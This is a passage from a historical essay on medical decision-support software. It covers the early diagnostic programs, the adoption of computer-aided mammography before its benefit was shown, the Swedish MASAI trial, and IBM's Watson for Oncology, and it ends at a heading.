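People who built or studied the early diagnostic programs have given many reasons why hospitals never adopted them. The programs were slow, few doctors had access to the computers that ran them, the medical knowledge was expensive to maintain, doctors feared lawsuits, and the programs fit poorly with how doctors worked. Records from the time support some of these explanations, but others come mostly from the builders' recollections, sometimes decades later.

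### Time, access and upkeep

Time is the best-documented obstacle. According to Miller, an INTERNIST-1 case took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary of findings, type it in and wait for the program to work through the case. Miller gave this figure in 2010, long after the event, but he had helped write the software. Users of a much faster program also complained about time in a 1980s survey, described below.

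Limited access was also a real barrier, but a temporary one. INTERNIST-1 ran on SUMEX-AIM, a shared research computer at Stanford, and nobody could get an account without support from a federal grant. That is enough to explain why it stayed out of routine care in the early 1980s, but not why most doctors in the 1990s didn't buy the same medical knowledge when it was sold on disk for office PCs.

The work of maintaining a knowledge base better explains why diagnostic programs were abandoned than why doctors didn't use them. Miller estimated the total work on the knowledge base for INTERNIST-1 and its successor at about 50 person-years, counting up to about 2010. Diagnostic knowledge was still easier to maintain than treatment knowledge. He estimated that only 1–3% of the known findings for a typical disease changed each year, whereas lists of the best treatments went out of date within a few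 years. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, noted that research groups rarely had the resources to maintain a knowledge base beyond an experiment. The Pittsburgh team did update its disease profiles almost daily, but INTERNIST-1 remained a research tool.

Van Ginneken put more weight on the programs being stand-alone. Doctors had to re-enter data that were already in the patient's notes, and they had to think of consulting the program. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has no reason to consult one, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, cites an experiment in which emergency department residents were over 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans, but their diagnoses were correct in fewer than 60% of cases.

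### What doctors wanted in 1980

Many observers at the time thought doctors disliked the programs because they feared for their jobs and standing. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, pointed out that such claims rested mainly on personal experience, and surveyed 146 doctors. Of these, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors who had not signed up; 149 had been approached, and 41% replied. Nearly half of all respondents had no experience with computers.

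The doctors rated what a consultation program ought to be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
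| display common sense | 0.75 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, doctors cared a great deal about explanations and hardly expected perfection. The researchers concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. They may be right, but the survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, and probably few of them had used such a program. MYCIN could justify its recommendations and still was never used on the wards, so explanations were clearly not enough.

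Teach and Shortliffe also listed 17 unwelcome effects that the programs might have. On average, the doctors thought only three of them likely: more government control over their practice, patients blaming the program for errors, and higher costs. They rated serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice claims, as slightly unlikely. Opinions on this varied widely, so some doctors must have worried about being sued. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that legal fear kept the programs out. It gives even less support to the idea that doctors feared for their jobs, since they thought the programs quite unlikely to reduce the need for specialists.

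They thought the least likely effect of a program was that it would waste their time, but people who later used such programs often disagreed.

The tutorial unexpectedly led the doctors to demand more of the programs. Fifteen researchers spoke about their systems, and half of the participants then filled in the questionnaire again. Their average rating for the demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though they ranked the demands in the same order. Their expectations about the effects on medicine hardly changed, and neither did the number of computer applications they were willing to accept, which was already high. Teach and Shortliffe admitted that many of these demands were beyond the computer science of the day.

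The sample was skewed toward people likely to favor the systems. Academics were overrepresented, and every respondent was either interested in the tutorial or connected with Stanford. Doctors in private practice, who would have made up most of the market, expected worse effects than the academics did.

### From the "Greek Oracle" to Quick Medical Reference

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) thought that early developers, themselves included, had helped to discourage doctors from using these systems by trying to build an oracle. A doctor would hand over the whole case and wait for the system to return a diagnosis.

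Miller's history gives the reasoning. A doctor facing a hard case can usually still do part of the diagnosis but is stuck on a specific question, such as which diseases could produce an odd pair of findings or which test would distinguish two suspected diseases. An oracle needs the entire case before it can answer, and it then tells the doctor a great deal they already know. It also leaves out the doctor, who has examined the patient and can tell which findings matter.

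Van Ginneken described another problem with oracles. If a disease is missing from the program's list, the doctor can't easily tell whether the program ruled it out or doesn't cover it. A doctor who knows the subject well enough to tell has less need of the program. Books also have limited coverage, but readers can see what a book covers.

Miller had already begun to build something different. In the early 1980s he wrote programs that displayed the INTERNIST-1 disease profiles on an IBM PC, at first so that Jack Myers could stop leafing through a printout several hundred pages long. These grew into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which kept the profiles and gave doctors several ways of using them, most of which took between a few seconds and a few minutes:

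- As an electronic textbook, it could list the most common findings in a disease, or the diseases that most resemble gout.
- Given a few findings, it ranked the diseases that might explain them. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it produced 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart's inner lining.
- It could criticise the doctor's own diagnosis by listing the findings that fitted, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next.
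- It could still run a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

In 1990 Masarie left the university to form a company that sold QMR, and First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Before anyone planned to sell the program, the developers had given demonstrations and free copies to doctors at meetings of the American College of Physicians. They found that doctors imagined functions the program lacked and overlooked the ones it had. An hour's lecture wasn't enough to correct these misunderstandings. Doctors needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them, in a tutorial that took three half-days.

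Sales eventually faltered, and QMR is no longer sold. Miller hypothesizes that First Databank trained its customers too little. Busy doctors may also have decided that the program was not worth three half-days of their time. Either way, QMR was a fair test of the "Greek Oracle" argument, because it did not act as an oracle or require a long consultation or a research computer. If those had been the main obstacles, QMR should have spread. Yet van Ginneken wrote in 1999 that no large diagnostic program had come into widespread use in internal medicine, and she named poor integration with routine care as a major reason. QMR had not solved that problem, since doctors still had to type in each patient's information.

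### The 1994 comparison of four programs

By the early 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale, but they had undergone little independent testing. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case using the vocabulary supplied by each program's developer, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also drew up their own lists.

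The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program scored best on every measure. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program suggested were relevant, so a doctor would have had to discard most of them. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had considered reasonable.

But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant once they saw them. This is the best argument for such programs in the comparison, because a good doctor could use that help. The comparison tested the programs' lists, so it couldn't show whether an ordinary doctor would have picked out those two from the rest. Berner and colleagues advised that only physicians who could recognise the relevant suggestions and ignore the others should use the programs. That restricts the benefit to doctors who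 already know a good deal about the problem.

### De Dombal's abdominal-pain program

One diagnostic program of the period had a long trial on real patients. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built it for sudden abdominal pain, where the urgent question is usually whether to operate. It was not strictly an expert system, because its probabilities came from the records of earlier patients. Hasman recounts that the team also tried using doctors' estimates, and that the program did much worse with those estimates.

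The program used Bayes's rule to choose among seven diagnoses, one of which was "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. For each diagnosis, it started with the share of patients who had it and multiplied this by how often each of the patient's findings occurred in it:

probability of a diagnosis ∝ share of patients with it × frequency of finding 1 × frequency of finding 2 × ...

In the first Leeds series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose a finding occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain (both frequencies are invented). Multiplying how common each diagnosis is by how often it produces the finding gives 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.196 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.098 for non-specific pain, so a patient with the finding is twice as likely to have appendicitis. In a hospital where only 14% of patients have appendicitis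 and 49% still have non-specific pain, both products would be 0.098 and the two diagnoses would be equally likely. A program that used the Leeds figures there would still rate appendicitis as twice as likely.

During 1971 the Leeds team ran the program on 304 emergency patients without showing its output to the surgeons. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. It correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors diagnosed 75.

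The doctors also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of collecting data for the computer. If so, much of the gain might have been possible without a computer.

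In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested the program in eight British hospitals, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the computers arrived and 65.3% after. Part of this gain came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, since a missing diagnosis counted as an error. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

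In four of the hospitals, the team also measured the effects of the form and the computer separately. Doctors there had been right in 45.7% of cases. The figure rose to 56.7% when they recorded symptoms and signs on a structured form, and to 64.8% when they also used the computer. The form alone therefore accounted for more than half of the combined improvement. Doctors who also received feedback on their own performance did slightly better still.

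A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed, or that doctors took more care because they were being watched. Adams and colleagues staggered the introduction of the tools in those four hospitals to guard against the second problem. They recommended wider use in the National Health Service, with projected savings of over £20 million a year in resources.

Results elsewhere were less encouraging. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that the program did worse than the doctors on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. An amended version reached 56–62%, still below the doctors.

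| Where | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight British hospitals (Adams and colleagues) | 68.2% | 45.6% before, 65.3% during (first doctor) |
| Three Scottish hospitals (Sutton) | 48–59% | 65% |

Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. His comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because he compared the program with doctors, while the eight-hospital trial measured doctors who had its help. Still, the fall in the program's own accuracy is hard to dispute, and Hasman gives two reasons for it. Family doctors send different kinds of patients to different hospitals, which changes how common each disease is, and doctors in different places meant different things by the same terms. He warned that these differences in meaning could even make the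 program dangerous, and training doctors took a lot of extra work.

A later review for the National Health Service, *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), found the same pattern across many tools. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it at an independent centre. For example, a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% at an independent centre would have about 92% for both where it was developed. The ratio was also about three times as high when a tool's own developers ran the test.

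Liu and colleagues found only one eligible study of the tools' effect on care, a trial with 5,193 patients that randomly assigned groups of doctors to different kinds of support. Doctors without a tool admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital, and those with one admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. The trial showed no clear difference in burst appendices or in operations that found nothing to treat, two outcomes that had improved so much in the before-and-after comparison. Liu and colleagues also calculated, on stated assumptions, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer program.

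Despite its favourable results, the Leeds program never came into large-scale use. Hasman blamed the five minutes that each case took, which adds up to 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. Records from the eight-hospital trial support his explanation. When Adams and colleagues encouraged doctors to consult the computer at once, the doctors ran it themselves in 44.5% of cases. A research assistant, whom an ordinary hospital did not have, ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 users who answered a questionnaire, 30% called it time-consuming when they were busy, although nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

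### What survived

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital released in 1986, outlasted most of its rivals because it became popular with American medical schools as a teaching aid. Students have time to type in a case and can learn from a long list of possible diagnoses.

In hospitals, developers turned to tasks for which the computer already had the data. Van Ginneken writes that laboratory results and vital signs were among the first structured data to reach hospital computers, and that programmers used them for alerts and reminders about dangerous values. Once doctors also prescribed by computer, software could check a new drug against the others a patient was taking. The MYCIN group had first wanted to build a similar prescription monitor.

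*Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* (Miller, 1994) defended the field by pointing to the success of such narrow tools. Articles on diagnostic programs often began by conceding that, after decades of work and millions of dollars, "none is in widespread use". Miller accepted that this was true of any single system but called it misleading, because diagnostic software of many kinds had become ubiquitous. Programs that interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, are one example of a specialised tool. The recording machine can pass the signal straight to the program, so nobody has to type in data or make a separate decision to ask for advice.

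He was right about the narrow tools, and their success supports the view that time and data entry were the main obstacles. But his reply is not a good defense of the general diagnostic programs. Miller expected electronic records to improve their prospects, but five years later specialist care was still mostly recorded on paper.

Overreach in this period consisted mainly of claiming too much for diagnostic programs, not of deploying them too widely. Forecasters had promised machines that would take over much of a doctor's thinking, companies sold programs after limited evaluation, and the Leeds group projected national savings from a trial without a randomised comparison. But hospitals did not build routine care around these programs, and most doctors never consulted one.

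## Computer-aided mammography: wide adoption before proof of benefit, 1998 to 2015

General diagnostic programs never became routine, but software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) did. In screening programmes, radiologists read large numbers of mammograms to find the four or five in every thousand that lead to a cancer diagnosis, and they inevitably miss some. Computer-aided detection (CAD) was supposed to catch the ones they missed. It also avoided the problem that had made the earlier programs fail, because it worked from the image and nobody had to type in the patient's findings.

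### How the software worked and why the FDA approved it

In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology in California. FDA (1998) described how a radiologist was to use it:

1. The radiologist reads the films in the usual way.
2. The radiologist switches on ImageChecker, which has scanned the films with a laser and searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer. A monitor shows the mammogram with markers on the suspicious areas.
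3. The radiologist goes back to the original film, looks again at each marked area and decides whether the woman needs more tests.

The approval recorded in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* covers only marking areas after the initial reading is complete. If radiologists read first and never drop a suspicion just because the software left it unmarked, CAD can add findings without making them miss any.

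R2's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA estimated that, of every 100 cancers, radiologists were finding about 80 and overlooking another ten, while the last ten looked benign. It said radiologists would find almost 88 with ImageChecker.

That estimate depended on old films. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000), for example, examined 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer had shown up at a later screening. Panels of radiologists, reading blind, judged that 115 of them should have led to a recall for more tests. The software had marked the cancer in 89 of those 115, or 77%.

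So CAD could have prevented up to 77% of such misses, provided that a radiologist acted on every correct mark. The study couldn't test that condition. In a clinic, a radiologist sees the one useful mark among many false ones, and most of the films are of healthy women. The team did measure how often 14 radiologists recalled patients before and after they got the software, and found no significant rise (8.3% before, 7.6% after), but recall rates don't show whether the radiologists found more cancers.

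An FDA database entry, *P970058 S012*, shows that R2 had been allowed to say that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of 30,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 found by screening. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more modest claim, that the software could lead to earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers, and only in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

### Extra payment and rapid adoption

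FDA approval in 1998 did not by itself lead to many sales of CAD systems. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

A law passed in 2000 required Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to pay more for mammograms that used new technology. Under the Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), the payment limit for a screening mammogram rose from $69.23 to $84.23 in April 2001 if software analysed the film. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) reports that CAD had its own fee of $17.14 by 2002, which rose to $19.13 in March 2003.

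Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for this coverage, which they considered critical to early sales. Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on a study of Medicare records led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, gives two other reasons Congress agreed. Members may have feared appearing to deny women an advance in breast cancer screening, and Congress had closed its own technology assessment office in 1995. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*, equipment makers and a patient group backed bills for higher payment, but the American College of Radiology wrote to the House of Representatives to oppose the bills' language.

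Use grew quickly from then on. The figures for 2004 and 2008 come from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), which counted Medicare claims nationwide.

| Year | Screening mammograms read with CAD | Women covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare, aged 68–89 | Health Imaging |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare, aged 68–89 | Health Imaging |
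| 2004 | 39% | Medicare | *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare | *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* |
| 2012 | 83% | A network of screening registries | Lehman and colleagues |

The timing is good evidence that payment drove adoption, but not proof. Clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography in these years, which made CAD easier to add, and many radiologists expected it to help them find cancers. Still, the payments made CAD financially attractive. California Healthline's *Study* put the price of a system in 2007 at $50,000 to $175,000 and Medicare's extra payment, which didn't depend on the software finding a cancer, at about $20. At that rate, ignoring running costs, a clinic would earn back the purchase price after 2,500 to 8,750 mammograms.

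### Fenton's before-and-after study, 2007

The first large test in ordinary American clinics came nine years after approval, when Fenton and his colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported the findings and the reaction. Fenton's team collected the results of 429,345 screening mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, and used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities had installed ImageChecker during that period, so the team could compare their results before and after installation.

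| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With CAD, radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms, and doctors did about three more biopsies. They found one more cancer per 20,000 mammograms, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, after adjustment for differences between patients and radiologists.

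The study provides much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to tell whether the rise in sensitivity was real. Fenton and his colleagues estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to find out.

The mix of cancers found also changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of detected cancers. The increase was plausible because CAD is good at spotting the tiny calcium deposits that often accompany DCIS, but whether finding more DCIS was good for patients became one of the main points of dispute.

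### The defenders' replies

Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive, so finding more of it meant catching cancer sooner. Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that they would never have caused the woman problems, or that ordinary screening would have caught them in time. Fenton's data couldn't show which view was right because they didn't include tumour size or deaths.

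Defenders also objected to the comparison. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned R2, said the women in the two groups had to be alike in every respect. In fact, the facilities without CAD had older patients with denser breasts, and more experienced radiologists. This is a fair objection to comparing the seven facilities with the other 36, but it applies less to the before-and-after figures, because patients and radiologists at the seven facilities were much the same in both periods.

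The American College of Radiology raised a different objection, that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD (ACR, 2007). This is true for any individual woman, but if CAD had been catching many cancers that radiologists would have missed, the detection rate should have risen, and it barely changed.

CAD maker iCAD pointed out that the study used software versions released five to nine years earlier, according to Health Imaging's *iCAD comments on NEJM study that knocks CAD*. Newer versions may well have been better. But a vendor can make this objection to almost any study with long follow-up, because the software changes while researchers wait for cancers to appear. Fenton and his colleagues knew of no study in ordinary clinics showing that the newer versions found more cancers.

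Hologic executives made perhaps the most reasonable complaint, telling Diagnostic Imaging that the CAD readings came from a period when radiologists were still learning to use the software, and that at least one facility had supplied only its first two months of readings. Fenton answered that the seven facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average. Leaving out the first three months at each made no real difference to the results, and the effects didn't fade with time.

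Some evidence also favoured CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that the radiologist Matthew Gromet found CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. His study relied on comparisons with earlier readings, so it had some of the same weaknesses as Fenton's. In a 2010 editorial, the epidemiologist Karla Kerlikowske used pooled results from several studies to estimate the effect of CAD on 100,000 women: 50 more cancer diagnoses, 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. Some women might accept 24 false alarms for each extra cancer found, but it was still unclear whether clinics were achieving even that.

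### Lehman's comparison, 2015

Lehman and colleagues designed their study to address several of these objections. They used only digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had read 625,625 mammograms, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. The researchers adjusted the main results for factors such as the woman's age and the time since her last mammogram.

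| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. To allow for learning, the team left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results stayed the same.

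The extra recalls found by Fenton had disappeared. One possible reason is that radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the marks because so many were false. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic view of CAD, the software would help find one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms.

More worrying, the 107 radiologists who worked sometimes with CAD and sometimes without had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues cautioned against overinterpreting a subgroup result, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder cases. But an earlier experiment suggests how the software could do harm. Patient Care Online reports that radiologists caught 37.4% of the visible masses that the software had failed to mark and that proved to be cancer within a year when they read without CAD,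 and 30.1% when they read with it. Some of them seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, a form of automation bias. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors and a paid adviser to R2, had warned against this in 2007.

This study was observational, and its data ended six years before publication, so it couldn't rule out a benefit from the latest software. By then, though, the burden of proof should have been on the sellers. Lehman and colleagues estimated that Americans were paying over $400 million a year for CAD.

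### What happened to the payment

Fenton's 2007 paper did little to slow adoption. CAD use among older Medicare patients had already reached 60.5% in 2006, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and it kept rising. One insurer, ODS Companies of Oregon, announced in June 2007 that it would stop paying for CAD because of the study, but it dropped the plan in July, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD still not out of the woods, despite Oregon payor's reversal*.

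The fees were only part of the cost. A later study by Fenton's group linked about $279 million in Medicare spending to CAD, according to The ASCO Post. Of that, $163 million was for the fees, $54 million for follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million for treating DCIS.

After Lehman's results came out in 2015, Fenton wrote a commentary, adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), urging Congress to end Medicare coverage. The separate payment ended soon afterwards because CAD had become routine, without anyone having to decide whether it worked. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes American doctors use, merged CAD into the mammography codes in 2017. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) explained that radiologists now typically used CAD with every mammogram and that the new codes reflected "the current standard of care". Medicare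 also dropped its separate CAD payment in 2017 and adopted the new codes a year later. Nevada Medicaid's *Replacement of Codes for Analog and Digital Mammography Exams* (2018) lists them, each "including computer-aided detection when performed". Clinics now received the same fee with or without the software.

### The MASAI trial of newer software

Newer mammography programs use deep learning, in which software learns what cancer looks like from large sets of images. At least one has been tested in a large randomised trial, which the older CAD software never was in the United States. CAD did have one such trial in England, described in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. But that trial tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers, so it couldn't show what CAD added for a radiologist who already worked alone, as most American radiologists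 did.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, which is standard practice in Sweden. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that in the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. The software had a larger role than CAD because it determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the trial tested it in that role.

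Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. This measure helps with the old argument over DCIS, because a program can raise its detection rate by finding harmless tumours, but that won't reduce the number of cancers that turn up later. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The trial showed that AI was not meaningfully worse, as it was designed to do, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance.

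Other results were clearly better with AI. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so detecting more cancers did not bring more false alarms, as it might have with CAD.

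In early 2026 MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, as AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* noted. The trial has not shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths. It also compared AI with two radiologists in one country's screening programme, so an American clinic where a single radiologist reads each mammogram can't assume the same gains.

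## Watson for Oncology, 2011 to 2022

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients, a more ambitious task than that of mammography software, which marked spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to re-examine. It was named after the computer that beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in February 2011, in front of 15 million viewers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson* that the scientist behind Watson was meanwhile urging caution inside the company.

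According to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed in March 2012 to develop a commercial product that would apply IBM's quiz-show technology to medical literature. IBM began selling the product, Watson for Oncology, about two years later.

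### How it chose a treatment

The fullest account of the product comes from STAT, a medical news site whose reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others in 2017. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints their investigation. Together with published studies, it shows roughly what happened when a doctor consulted the program:

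1. Someone entered the patient's details, such as the type and stage of the tumour, genetic markers, earlier treatment and other illnesses.
2. The program matched these details against its training and sorted the possible treatments into three groups: recommended (green), for consideration (orange or yellow) and not recommended (red).
3. It searched the medical literature for articles to display beside each treatment.

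The breast cancer module could draw on 270 patient attributes, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). In practice doctors entered far fewer. A Danish team used 17 per patient and a Korean team 13, according to *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020). IBM said the software could extract information from written records, though a clinician had to check it. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in the details.

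A couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment Watson should recommend. The program cited articles to support its recommendations, but the literature did not determine them, and sometimes an article didn't fit the treatment. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although he normally used these drugs only when it had. The supporting article was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the program could not show why it had recommended the drug for his patient.

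STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a tumour had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation oncologist pointed out that there was little evidence for any option, and that without evidence she couldn't know whether a treatment should be marked green, meaning recommended, but the group still had to assign the colours.

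Much of the training used invented patients. The trainers had relied on a few hypothetical cases and on the preferences of a few specialists, according to internal IBM slides that STAT later obtained and that Becker's Hospital Review summarised in *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. In 2017 the plan for bladder cancer was to add real Sloan Kettering cases in later sessions. But those cases would only have reinforced the hospital's preferences, because the training took no account of whether the patients had lived longer.

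Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this an "unapologetic bias" and defended it. He argued that experience with thousands of patients was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely saw a given cancer should have access to that experience. His argument is reasonable for a product sold as Sloan Kettering's opinion.

### What buyers heard

IBM's publicity emphasized how much text Watson had processed. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* reports that the total had reached nearly 15 million pages by the end of 2015, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals. One sales representative spoke of identifying "even new approaches" to cancer care. When STAT asked whether training at a single hospital made the advice biased, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said the amount of data removed the bias. IBM later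 said she had meant Watson in general.

Some customers did not realize that Watson's advice came from one hospital in Manhattan. A surgeon at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that it held data on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, most of them outside the United States. They paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. After nearly six years of work, the program covered seven cancers. The only studies of it were conference abstracts, and in all but one the researchers were paying customers, IBM staff or both. Neither American nor South Korean regulators required a clinical trial, and American law exempts some decision-support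 software from review. Yoon Sup Choi, a Korean investor and researcher, thought a trial was too risky for IBM because hospitals were already buying the product and a poor result would have hurt sales.

Andrew Norden, who was a senior doctor at Watson Health until August 2017, argued that Watson didn't need a trial because nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because the benefit of a parachute is obvious without a trial, while nobody knew whether cancer patients did better when their doctors consulted Watson. Selling the program for routine care before anyone knew this was overdeployment, regardless of how good its advice was.

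### The separate project at MD Anderson

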